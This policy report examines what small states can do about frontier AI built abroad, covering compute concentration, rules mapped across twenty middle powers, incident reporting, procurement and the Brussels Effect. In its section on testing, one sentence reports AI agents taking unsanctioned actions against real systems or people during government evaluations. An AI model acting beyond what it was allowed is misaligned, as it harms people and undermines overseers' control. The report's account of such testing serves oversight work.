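# Small countries and frontier AI: what their regulators can influence, and how they are represented in global negotiations

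## Who builds frontier AI, and what would it mean for a small country to influence it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One such model can draft a contract, write code, interpret an X-ray and answer a pupil's homework question without separate training for each task. Companies build products such as chatbots and coding assistants on top of it. A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, train these models, while people in almost every country use them. Other governments have to work out whether their regulators, parliaments and testing bodies can change how a model is built and released, or only how people use it within their borders. Many also ask to take part in international negotiations that might produce common rules.

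A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models, and its host state is the state where it has its headquarters. Because the frontier moves as models improve, lawmakers who want to regulate it need a fixed threshold. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 sets one at 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the two best-known developers outside the United States and China, Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada, both fall below that threshold.

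### From training to local use

The first stage is training, in which thousands of specialised chips process an enormous body of text, images and code and adjust the model's weights, which are billions of numerical settings, until the model predicts that material well. Further rounds teach it to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Training determines most of what the model can do, and this affects every product that runs on it. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce such imagery, but someone may produce it wherever the model is available. Legal authority over training belongs mainly to the host state, which can license the company, tax it and impose duties on it through domestic law. A country with a foreign company's data centre in its territory also has some influence, although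 Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, caution that neither a headquarters nor a production site gives a government control by itself.

Testing begins during training and continues after it. The developer's own staff, outside contractors and sometimes a government body check whether the model can help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it acts against instructions. The tests also carry risks. In July 2026 the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute reported nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents (models that act through software tools) took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Government testers outside the host state generally see an unreleased model because the developer agrees to show it. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues survey, only the European Union legally requires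 developers to evaluate their models.

A developer can offer a model through its own app, sell other companies access over the internet, or publish the weights so that anyone can download and run them. Once the weights are published, nobody can recall them, and governments can regulate only the people who use or distribute the model. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the host state keeps strong control. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent a private letter under export-control law to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), the directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until Washington lifted the controls. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, a policy podcast,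 Fable 5 went live on a Tuesday and was offline by Friday. No regulator in Estonia or Barbados has a comparable legal instrument.

Any state can, however, decide whether a company may sell a product on its territory, and it has the most authority over local use. Consumer law, data-protection law, medical licensing and the terms on which ministries buy software all apply to a hospital or bank that uses an AI product, regardless of who trained the underlying model. Researchers distinguish the model layer, meaning the trained model and its developer, from the application layer, meaning the products that run on the model and the people and firms that use them. A small country has plenty of law that covers the application layer but has difficulty regulating the model layer.

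### How concentrated development is

Computing capacity is the usual yardstick because training a frontier model requires a great deal of it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, November 2025) gave the United States about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. It used data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips and data centres, whose American and Chinese shares described large groups of linked chips as of May 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported, from customs records, that 72 percent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The two measures count different things, so the difference between 75 and 72 percent does not indicate an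 American decline. Recent additions suggest the American share is rising. The United States took about 78 percent of the capacity that came into use in the first half of 2026, according to an explainer on chips and electricity from the Hindi-language news site ABP Live, which cites Epoch AI.

These shares are all rough. The American, Chinese and other G7 totals in the blueprint of Abecassis and colleagues add up to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts world capacity at 17.1 million, so the 75, 15 and 5 percent split is based on less than a tenth of that capacity. The Chinese data are the weakest. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats them as lower-bound estimates, and Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third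 of the country's stock. Despite this uncertainty, the United States leads by a wide margin on every count.

The number of chips in a country is also an imperfect guide to frontier development there because, as Epoch AI points out, the top developers do not use most of the world's AI computing power. The computation used to train notable models is more concentrated than the chips are, with the United States and China accounting for nearly all of it, according to Dror Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's model database by country. Ownership is more concentrated still, as Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

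Stanford HAI counts $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2025 against $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. This overstates the gap because it excludes the Chinese government funds that also finance the industry, as Quartz noted. Spending on AI infrastructure may be a fairer comparison. Abecassis and colleagues cite expected spending of over $300 billion for American companies in 2025 and nearly $100 billion for China, or about 3 to 1.

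For a small country, the absolute sums matter more than the ratio. Abecassis and colleagues project that a single leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the chip cluster behind it will cost $5.7 billion and $20.6 billion in those years. Singapore, among the richest small states, has put a little over S$1 billion (about US$785 million) of public money into its national AI strategy, according to *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies. That is less than the projected cost of one leading training run in 2026. A small country therefore can't realistically gain influence by building a national frontier model, and Abecassis and colleagues doubt that even a mid-sized economy could keep up alone.

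### Small states and AI middle powers

At the United Nations, a small state is usually one with roughly ten million inhabitants or fewer. *Small States and the Multilateral System* (Lupel, Pitakdumrongkit and Ng, 2024) reports that the Forum of Small States, an informal group that Singapore convenes at the UN, has 108 members with populations near or under that number. That is more than half of all UN members. Estonia has about 1.4 million people, Singapore about six million and Barbados fewer than 300,000.

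An AI middle power is a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some influence through its market, its region or its rules. Canada and Australia are typical, with rich markets of tens of millions of people. Canada also has Cohere, which develops general-purpose models just short of the frontier. A small country can also be a middle power. Singapore probably is, with more than 70 data centres, offices of the large American and Chinese technology companies and an active part in writing international AI guidance. Estonia's influence comes largely from its membership of the European Union, where it votes on rules for a market with some three hundred times its own population. Barbados has neither a large market nor membership of a comparable bloc.

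Most of the literature deals with countries like Canada and Australia, partly out of habit. Lupel and colleagues observe that analysts of world order tend to look at states with big armies and big economies. The methods researchers choose also tend to leave out smaller countries. Schwab and colleagues define their group by market, regional influence or regulatory activity, which brings in Kenya and Nigeria but leaves little reason to include a country with hardly any AI law. They also note that the Stanford index counts AI bills only in G20 states. Brookings asks which countries could pool enough capital, chips and industry to keep some independence from the two leaders, and looks to Europe, Japan and South Korea. Liu and Turobov profile Singapore but not Estonia or Barbados. Work on small states also leans towards wealthy ones. The RSIS commentary, for example, draws its main examples from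 Singapore, Switzerland, Ireland, Estonia and the Nordic countries. A finding about Canada may hold for Estonia, but with less certainty, and with much less for Barbados.

### What oversight institutions can do

An oversight institution is a public body that can question, inspect or test. The details vary by country, but each of the main kinds has typical powers and faces its own obstacle when the developer is abroad.

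| Institution | Usual powers | Obstacle with a foreign developer |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator (data protection, consumer, competition) | Order a change, fine, demand documents, inspect premises | Needs a local office, local assets or customers the company wants to keep |
| Court | Order a change, award damages, interpret the law | Acts only when someone brings a case; may need a foreign court to enforce the judgment |
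| Parliamentary committee | Summon witnesses, question them in public, publish a report | Cannot force a witness who stays abroad to appear |
| Public auditor | Inspect how ministries buy and use AI, publish findings | Has authority over the ministries and none over the developer |
| AI safety institute | Test advanced models, publish or pass on results | Often depends on the developer for access; usually cannot forbid a release |

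The weakness in the last row is widespread. Schwab and colleagues find that almost every evaluation body in their twenty jurisdictions lacks the power to act on what it discovers. Publishing findings is the power that works best across borders. A small country's fine may be trivial to a company with billions in revenue, and its summons has no force abroad, but a documented flaw in a model is as useful to a regulator in Washington or Brussels as to the institute that found it.

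### Four levels of influence

Influence can range from a rule for one country's classrooms to a change in how a company trains its models, so this section describes it on a scale of four levels. The examples below use an invented country of two million people and an invented foreign developer whose chatbot is popular there.

1. **How people use a model in the country.** The education ministry forbids schools to let the chatbot mark final examinations. The developer changes nothing.
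2. **Which product the developer offers there.** The data-protection authority objects to a feature that stores users' conversations, and the developer switches the feature off for users in that country.
3. **Which product the developer offers everywhere.** The developer finds two versions of the chatbot too expensive to maintain and removes the storage feature in every market.
4. **How the developer trains, tests and releases its models.** The country's AI safety institute discovers that an unreleased model gives workable help with disabling hospital networks. The developer retrains the model before release and adds the institute's test to its checks on all later models.

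Levels 1 and 2 belong to the application layer and level 4 to the model layer. Whether a demand moves from level 2 to level 3 depends heavily on divisibility, meaning how cheaply a company can offer different versions of a product in different countries. When separate versions are expensive, a company may apply one jurisdiction's rule in other markets too, a pattern known as the Brussels Effect after the seat of the EU institutions. The scale measures reach, and a higher level is not always worth more to the country. For example, a sound rule on examinations could matter more to its pupils than a small change to a worldwide product.

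International negotiation offers another route to level 4, because states that agree on testing or release rules can ask host states to enforce them. Some organisations cannot give every government its own seat on a governing body, so they use constituency seats, which groups of states share and fill with a common representative. Holding or sharing a seat places a country on the scale only if doing so changes a decision that eventually alters what developers or the users of their products do.

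At any level, a change counts as influence only if it would not have happened anyway. Suppose the developer removes the storage feature worldwide a month after the data-protection authority's order. The developer may already have planned to remove it, a much larger market may have outlawed it that spring, or customers may have complained. If any of these would have produced the same result without the order, the order had no influence on the worldwide product.

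Nobody can observe what a company would otherwise have done, so judgments about influence have to rest on indirect evidence. A change is good evidence if it applies only in the country that demanded it, since a general product plan would not explain that limit, or if the company reverses it after the demand lapses. The Fable 5 case is unusually clear because Anthropic had launched the model only days before the letter, withdrew it at once and kept it offline until the controls ended. Dated internal documents also help where they exist. A company statement thanking a regulator for its input is much weaker evidence, because a company can easily say this even if the regulator changed nothing.

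The same test can miss real influence. A developer that expects a rule may change its product before any authority issues an order, leaving no demand or concession in the public record. Joint pressure is harder to assess. If ten small regulators make the same demand and the company gives way, it might have done the same for nine, so no single regulator passes the test even though the ten together clearly changed what the company did. For joint action, it is better to compare the result with what the company would have done if none of the ten had made the demand.

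## What rules have countries without a frontier developer written, and whom do they bind?

In countries without a frontier developer, most rules on general-purpose AI apply to someone other than the company that built the model, such as a bank, a court, a ministry or an online platform. The most detailed evidence is an August 2026 working paper by Schwab and colleagues, who read the rules of twenty AI middle powers provision by provision. Public inventories such as the OECD's often list a country's laws and strategies without recording what duties they impose, who must follow them and what the penalties are.

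### Sample and method

The sample is Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Schwab and colleagues chose them to cover nine world regions and to suit the languages their team could read. They scored each one except the EU on economic weight, defence, resources and computing, diplomacy, domestic institutions and role in international AI governance. The scores range widely, from 3.42 out of 10 for Kenya to 8.15 for France, but the sample is not representative, and the team warns against generalising from it. Only Singapore, Switzerland and Israel have roughly ten million people or fewer, and all three are rich.

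Between 8 June and 30 July 2026 the researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators. They found 101 relevant instruments, a term that covers statutes, guidance, national strategies and bills not yet passed. General-purpose AI is a wider class than frontier AI, so some of these also deal with less capable models. The team left out defence rules, court judgments and most voluntary promises by companies. It coded 382 provisions in four areas, which follow a model from before its release until after it has caused harm:

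- **Risk assessment:** someone has to consider whether general-purpose AI could seriously harm a whole sector or society.
- **Evaluation:** someone has to measure what a model does, or check claims about it.
- **Prohibitions and monitoring:** the rule forbids a use, a capability or an outcome, or requires someone to watch for breaches.
- **Incident reporting:** someone has to notify a named body after a serious harm, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure.

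The team also recorded 205 confirmed absences, entering each only after it had completed the search for that country and area and found nothing. These records let a reader distinguish a country that has no duty from one that nobody examined. South Africa has confirmed absences in all four areas because its government withdrew the draft national AI policy in April 2026 before adopting it. A confirmed absence is less certain than a provision anyone can read, because a better search might overturn it. A language model proposed 471 of the 587 entries, and a researcher checked each against the original text.

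The mapping measures what the rules require, not their effects. A country with many provisions may enforce none of them. The method also tends to give higher counts to long, detailed documents.

### Many provisions, few duties on developers

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas, according to the paper's abstract, but the figure in its conclusion is fifteen. The text and the main table are inconsistent on whether Taiwan has any evaluation provision, which could explain the difference. Eleven jurisdictions, including France and Germany through EU law, cover all four areas. Only five (the EU, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and Brazil) have more than one provision in each area.

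Only 85 of the 382 provisions (22 percent) are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for 44 of those. About half the jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own. Binding provisions often apply to parties other than the companies that provide models. The United Kingdom, a large country with no frontier developer by this paper's definition, has twelve binding provisions, all in its online-safety and criminal statutes, and none imposes a duty on a model provider. Brazil's rules include duties on courts that adopt AI and on people who distribute synthetic campaign material.

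The gap is clearest in evaluation, where Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions, of which six are binding. Ninety allow or require an organisation to assess itself, and most name a kind of test but don't define a failing result. According to the abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but the detailed findings list Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 Framework Act as binding on the company that built the model. The EU therefore has the only undisputed duty of this kind, and South Korea may have another.

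These two are also the only jurisdictions that base duties on a property of the model itself, and they set different thresholds. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, though the developer can contest this. South Korea sets the figure at 10^26 and adds two conditions, one on how advanced the model is and one on how severe its effects could be. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations therefore falls into the EU's strictest class but not South Korea's.

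In the other areas too, the rules tend not to reach the developer. Fewer than a quarter of the risk-assessment provisions require anyone to send the result to an authority. Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 forbid a use and only 24 forbid a capability. A regulator can test for a capability before release, but it can usually enforce a ban on a use only after someone has broken it. More than half of the prohibitions include no way to detect a breach.

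Governments have mostly given responsibility for AI to institutions they already had. Of the 144 public bodies in the dataset, only 31 are new and specific to AI. Four of those have or would have enforcement powers: the European AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner that has only been proposed in a bill. A financial supervisor or data-protection authority can act quickly because it already has powers over local firms.

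Guidance can put more pressure on those local firms than its legal status suggests. An expert on Japan told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". A bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores central-bank guidance risks its licence. In Chile, according to another expert, commercial chatbots began to identify themselves as AI after the consumer agency recommended it, although industry initially resisted. If the recommendation caused the change, it influenced the product offered in the country (level 2), but the evidence is one interview, and the companies may have had other reasons. None of the three examples involves a change to the underlying model.

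The three small states in the sample have taken different approaches. Singapore has thirteen instruments and 27 provisions, but its detailed testing guidance is voluntary. Its firmest commitment on evaluation is that the government itself will test frontier models. Israel has eight provisions, several of which work through existing financial supervision. Switzerland has only one mapped instrument. Outside experts attributed this to the country's reliance on the EU AI Act, which also applies to many companies outside the EU.

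### The Kenyan and Nigerian drafts

Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have some of the most demanding proposals. All four are larger than the small states this report covers, but they face the same difficulty with foreign developers. When the mapping closed, each had a bill that would impose duties on AI providers, but none had passed it. Two experts expected Chile's bill, which had been before the legislature since 2024, to go no further in its existing form.

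Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill of 2026 would create a commissioner with power to investigate complaints, impose penalties and require companies to change how their algorithms work, according to iAfrica's *Kenya's Senate Debates AI Bill That Would Criminalize Deepfakes*. It would sort AI systems into four risk tiers and set up a public register of high-risk ones, such as those in healthcare, education and finance. Anyone who misuses AI-generated content could face a fine of up to 5 million shillings or two years in prison.

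Critics warned that the burden would fall on local firms. HapaKenya's *Kenya’s proposed AI Bill is a threat to innovation and freedom* (2026) reported the concern that Kenyan firms building on models such as GPT or Llama might be technically unable to produce the audit trails the bill would require. Only the developer knows how it trained the model, yet the local firm could be penalized for missing records. If the developer declined to help, the firm might have to stop using the model, and the rule would restrict what Kenyans can use without changing how the developer works.

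On 7 October the technology committee of Kenya's Senate recommended that the AI bill not proceed. Ngugi (2026) attributes this to fears that harsh penalties and compliance rules could stifle local innovation (*Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*). The committee also heard repeatedly that a law would be premature until the government finished its national AI policy (iAfrica, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*). Senators could act on the advice at a second reading listed for 26 November, but the Senate had not published the outcome by 1 December. The draft policy would extend oversight to foreign AI systems whose outputs people use in Kenya. The High Court has given the government and Parliament until 13 May 2027 to settle a legal and policy framework.

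Nigeria's bill covers AI within a wider law on the digital economy and electronic government. It would require providers to assess risks, let a regulator accredit AI auditors and have the minister publish a yearly compliance report. It contains no prohibitions on general-purpose AI and no duty to report incidents. THISDAYLIVE's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026) reported on 9 July that the act was expected to be ready within weeks. T&Legal's *Governing Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's report on a summit held that month, still described the bill as proposed. It also noted that Nigeria, like most African countries, relies on strategies and existing law.

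### What happens when a model fails

Incident reporting shows in practice what it means to bind only the local user. Schwab and colleagues describe a working duty as a chain of four parts: a body that receives the report, an event that triggers it, a deadline and a consequence for silence. They found 27 reporting provisions. Nineteen state no consequence, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. The main rules differ in whom they cover:

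| Rule | Who has to report | Recipient | Deadline | Consequence for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | European AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Fine |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National authorities or, for some providers, the AI Office | Varies with severity | Fine |
| Brazil, judicial resolution (2025) | Courts that use generative AI | Another state body | 72 hours | Corrective measures |
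| India, intermediary rules (2026) | Online intermediaries, for certain offences | Appropriate authority | None | Loss of protection from liability |
| South Korea, financial guidelines (2026) | Financial companies | Financial supervisor | "Immediately" | None; the guidelines are voluntary |

Outside the EU, no binding rule in force requires the provider of a model to report a serious incident.

Suppose a hospital in a small country uses software built on a foreign model to draft medication instructions. The developer updates the model, the software begins to omit a warning about combining two drugs, and a patient becomes seriously ill. Under the country's data-protection law, the hospital may have nothing to report, because no personal data has leaked. A cybersecurity rule may not require a report either, because nobody has attacked the system and it is still running. If neither applies,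 no authority hears of the failure.

Now suppose the country does require hospitals to report serious AI incidents. The health ministry learns of the injury, but the hospital cannot see what the developer changed, so its report may not identify the cause. The ministry can order the hospital to stop using the software, but it may be unable to make the developer explain the update, correct it or warn hospitals elsewhere. The developer may have received similar complaints from other customers, but local law does not require it to share them. The cases might never be connected, because none of the mapped rules makes any body responsible for combining reports across providers and models.

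Better reporting triggers would repair part of this chain. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, for example, tells financial firms to report suspicions that arise from generative AI or deepfakes, so it can identify AI cases within an existing system. Schwab and colleagues suggest that a country could reach the developer by keeping its own incident database and sharing it with the European AI Office, which has powers over model providers. This would cost far less than building a new regulator, but the small country would depend on the Office to give its cases priority.

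### Small administrations and public procurement

Even a well-drafted law needs people to enforce it, and the Cayman Islands, a British territory of 89,000 people, has a small civil service and no dedicated AI regulator. Deasey-Weinstein, who leads the AI strand of the territory's national digital strategy, argues in *When the framework doesn't fit* that a stand-alone regulator would be illogical at that scale. The government is looking instead to give AI work to the financial regulator and the Office of the Ombudsman, which already handle risk-based supervision and cross-border compliance. She also sees an advantage in being small, because all the relevant decision-makers fit in one room and can revise a pilot within months. That is plausible, but she is describing her own programme and gives no results from such a pilot.

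Larger administrations have struggled with the same task. According to Deasey-Weinstein, the EU set aside roughly €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, but only 8 of its 27 member states had designated single points of contact when she wrote.

Figures for small regulators are scarce. In *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels*, Shareef estimates that the data-protection authorities of small island states have one to five technical staff, compared with hundreds in Europe. He has first-hand experience of the problem as a former minister of state in the Maldives, but he does not name the authorities or give their budgets. The mapping by Schwab and colleagues cannot confirm his range because it covers regulators' powers, not their staff or budgets. If Shareef's range is roughly right, such an authority could hardly audit a complex AI system while also handling ordinary privacy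 complaints.

Governments can regulate through public procurement without passing a new statute. A ministry can require in a tender that the supplier name the underlying model, provide test results, give notice before the model changes and report serious failures by a set deadline. A supplier must accept these terms to win the sale and can lose the contract if it breaks them. For the hospital above, such terms would supply all four parts of the reporting chain between the hospital and its supplier, but the supplier would still need the developer's cooperation to explain a fault in the model.

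During a UNDP programme on AI trust and safety, officials and others in Trinidad and Tobago identified procurement as a way to influence AI suppliers. UNDP's *Small States, Big Signals* (2026), which draws on eleven countries and territories, argues that clear contract terms and guidance for public servants give a government more control than waiting for legislation. Several institutions in Trinidad and Tobago share responsibility for AI, so the ministry buying a system may be the only one with direct influence over the supplier. UNDP, which works with the country's government on AI policy, does not cite a contract under which a vendor changed its product, so the case so far supports procurement as a method but provides little evidence of its effect.

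Japan, a much larger buyer, has a more developed system. Its 2026 guideline on generative AI sets testing requirements for suppliers through check sheets, with verification before release and again after a major model update. These terms bind only companies that sell to the government. A private clinic or bank that buys the same product is protected by them only if it copies them into its own contract.

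Small buyers also have less bargaining power. Shareef notes that a small state buying a digital identity system may find two credible vendors where a larger buyer finds twenty, and that the contract is worth very little to a global supplier. He proposes standard terms, including advance notice of model changes that affect who qualifies for a service and a machine-readable list of training-data sources, subcontractors and the countries involved. Standard terms could help because a supplier can prepare the documents once and reuse them. A small government would do better to ask for evidence the developer already produces for a larger market than for a special version of the model.

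Several governments could also buy together. Shareef proposes collective bargaining and shared technical staff through regional organisations such as the Caribbean Community and the Pacific Islands Forum. With a joint tender, a supplier would lose more money by refusing, and the governments could share the cost of checking its answers. But they would first have to agree on what to buy and on the terms.

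## When does one country's rule change an AI product everywhere?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford developed the theory of the Brussels Effect, and the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, is a well-known example. To comply, many companies rebuilt how they stored data and recorded users' consent, and then had little reason to keep a weaker system elsewhere. Researchers distinguish a *de facto* effect, in which companies offer the compliant product abroad even where no law requires it, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments copy the rule. The de facto effect can extend a demand from level 2 (the product offered in one country) to level 3 (the product offered everywhere).

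### Bradford's conditions in a country of five million

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) restates and extends Bradford's conditions. The market has to be large enough that multinational companies would rather comply than leave. The rule has to be stricter than rules elsewhere, since otherwise it would not change products sold there. The regulator needs the expertise to write a workable rule and the means to enforce it. Demand has to be fairly inelastic, meaning that customers keep buying even if compliance makes the product more expensive or worse. Finally, making separate versions for different markets has to be expensive (the divisibility condition).

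A country of five million people does not have a large enough market. The EU has about ninety times as many people, and even very high incomes can make up only part of that difference.

Strictness is easier for a small country, because its parliament can pass as demanding a law as any other. But the law changes a product only if it requires something companies don't already do. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares a draft of the EU's safety measures with what leading AI companies had already adopted voluntarily. Where the two match, a rule can stop a company from dropping a practice later, but it doesn't change the product now. The same is true of a small country's rule that repeats an EU requirement.

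Small countries usually have weak regulatory capacity, as Shareef's staffing estimate for small island states suggests. A rich country of five million can hire more people, but it competes for them with companies that pay better.

Whether demand is inelastic doesn't depend on a country's population. If a country's offices and schools rely on a chatbot, they may keep paying for it even if complying with a rule makes it slightly slower or more cautious. But if a rival chatbot is nearly as good and doesn't comply, they may switch to it, and the rule would mostly hurt the company that complied.

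Divisibility depends mainly on the product and the wording of the rule, but the size of the country also has some effect. A separate version that costs $5 million works out at a dollar per inhabitant in a country of 5 million people and about a cent in the EU. The company can recover that cost much more easily in the EU, so if a separate version is expensive, it is more likely to withdraw from the small country than from the EU.

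### The company's four responses

A company that faces a new rule can ignore it, leave the country, make a local version or change the product everywhere. A company that cares only about money will choose whichever costs it least.

Suppose a foreign chatbot company expects to earn $50 million in the country while the rule is in force. The fine for breaking the rule is $100 million, and the company thinks there is a 60 percent chance it would have to pay, so the expected penalty is $60 million. These figures and those in the table are invented. The table gives costs in millions of dollars.

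| Response | Cost to the company | Cheap local version | Expensive local version | Cheap global change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the rule | Expected penalty | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Leave | Local profit lost | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Make a local version | Building and running it separately | 5 | 80 | 5 |
| Change the product everywhere | Engineering, plus any profit lost worldwide | 200 | 200 | 2 |
| **Cheapest response** | | **Local version** | **Leave** | **Change everywhere** |

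In the first case, the country gets the product it wanted and nobody else is affected, which is level 2 influence. In the second, the country loses the product. Only the third case reaches level 3, because the change matters little to the company. Correcting a misleading warning or removing a feature that few people use might cost less than maintaining two versions.

The value of the country's market also limits what the company will spend on compliance. However large the fine, the company will not spend more than $50 million, because leaving would cost it that much. The fine matters only if the country can collect it. If the company has no office or assets there and puts the chance of paying at 4 percent, the expected penalty falls to $4 million. Ignoring the rule is then cheaper than making even the $5 million version.

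If the EU had the same rule and the company earned the same profit per person there, leaving would cost it about $4.5 billion. Assuming the other costs stay the same and the EU can enforce the rule, the company with the $80 million local version would stay and make a European version, because that is still cheaper than the $200 million global change. It would change the product everywhere only if the separate version cost more than $200 million. A large market can therefore make a company comply there without being enough by itself to make it comply worldwide.

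The calculation leaves out reputation. Customers elsewhere may hear that a regulator found a product unsafe, or ask why they get the weaker version. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that some buyers may treat EU compliance as a sign that a product is trustworthy, which would lower the net cost of changing it globally. The calculation also leaves out the advantage a competitor gains if the company leaves, and the chance that the company's home government will retaliate through trade.

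A small country's rule has more effect when a company expects other countries to copy it, but that expectation can lead the company either to change its product everywhere or to resist the rule. If forty countries each demanded a different $5 million version, the total cost would be $200 million, and a company that expected still more such demands might as well change the product everywhere. But a company might also refuse the first country an inexpensive concession so that others don't ask for one, and it may fight the rule harder than local profits alone would justify.

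### Does compliance change the model?

Researchers disagree about how much a separate version of an AI product costs. According to Schwab and colleagues' summary, Christoph (2026) argues that AI compliance is divisible in a way that GDPR compliance was not, because the trained model can stay the same in every market while the risk assessments and disclosures around it differ. A developer can give European customers the full set of documents and supply the bare minimum elsewhere. This is cheap because the expensive part, training the model, is already done. On this view, EU rules mostly produce level 2 influence, much of it paperwork. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where the EU may eventually require changes to the model itself, if it specifies them early enough to shape development.

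Iradukunda (2025), whose argument Schwab and colleagues also report, reaches the opposite conclusion, based on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can voluntarily follow the code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, according to the think tank interface. Iradukunda argues that the chapter's measures act on the model throughout, and that customising a model for each market would cost so much that the code becomes a global baseline for the companies that sign it. The code would then have level 4 influence, on how developers train, test and release their models.

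Each argument fits some duties better than others:

| What EU rules ask of a developer | Could the developer confine it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Give technical documents to the authorities | Yes, at little cost |
| Publish a summary of the training content | No, because anyone can read a published summary |
| Have outside experts test a very capable model | Hardly, if the same model serves every market |
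| Monitor the model after release | Partly, by keeping separate records for European users |
| Protect the model from theft | No, because a stolen copy works anywhere |
| Mark text as AI-generated | Yes, but separate versions need a lot of computing |

How the developer fixes a problem also matters. If an outside test shows that a model gives dangerous help with biology, the developer can retrain it, which changes it for everyone. Or it can put a filter in front of the model that blocks such questions, and switch it on only for users in Europe. The first fix supports Iradukunda and the second Christoph, although the same rule could lead to either.

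Watermarking is the best recent case of a worldwide change. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect. Plain text is difficult to mark because there is no image or file in which to hide a signal. Anthropic's method appears to slightly influence the model's choice of words, creating a pattern that software can later recognise. According to *The EU AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, Anthropic applied this method to its models globally and explicitly linked the decision to the Act.

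Many users objected to a technique that alters the text they asked for, so customer demand is an unlikely explanation. Slaughter and May suggest that Anthropic may have acted mainly to save computing capacity, since running different models in different regions is expensive. This explanation fits the Brussels Effect well, because that expense is the cost of separating the EU product from the one sold elsewhere. If Anthropic would not have marked text without the Act, this is level 3 influence by the EU. Slaughter and May also expect some companies to delay or withhold features in Europe, which would amount to partly leaving the market.

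In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to follow the EU AI Act's rules outside the EU too for some products that the Act classes as high-risk, such as medical devices and certain tools for managing workers. They thought this less likely for credit scoring, where companies already build for regional markets. Nobody can test most of these predictions yet, because the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 and, for systems built into regulated products, August 2028.

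Copying by other governments has also been limited. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* identifies Peru as an imitator and otherwise finds only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. Slaughter and May also see common features in South Korean law, and call the overall picture mixed. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, concludes that the Act's external impact fits experimentalist governance better than Bradford's theory. In experimentalist governance, authorities try out rules and revise them based on each other's experience. A small country could contribute a good idea to that process, even though its market is too small to force a change.

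### What EU membership adds

Estonia would provide very little of an AI developer's revenue. But as an EU member, it applies the same AI Act as 26 other countries, so a developer would have to leave the whole EU market, not just Estonia, to avoid the Act.

In return, Estonia's own regulator has little authority over frontier developers under the Act. The Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Office also oversees AI systems whose maker built the underlying model, and AI built into very large platforms and search engines. National authorities enforce the rules for other AI systems. If a Tallinn company sells a recruitment tool built on an American model, the Estonian authority can act on the tool, at level 1 or 2, but the AI Office handles faults in the model itself.

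Estonian firms and officials can still tell the Commission about such a fault. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models. Small countries outside the EU have no vote on its legislation, though they may benefit when a company applies an EU rule worldwide. Siegmann and Anderljung advise governments elsewhere to participate more in the EU's regulatory process because they are likely to feel some of its effects anyway.

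Pooling also helps with staffing. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, approve of central enforcement partly because 27 national authorities would otherwise compete for the same few specialists. Even so, the EU's evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before the new powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That is far more than a small country could assign, but not many for examining every leading model from the United States and China.

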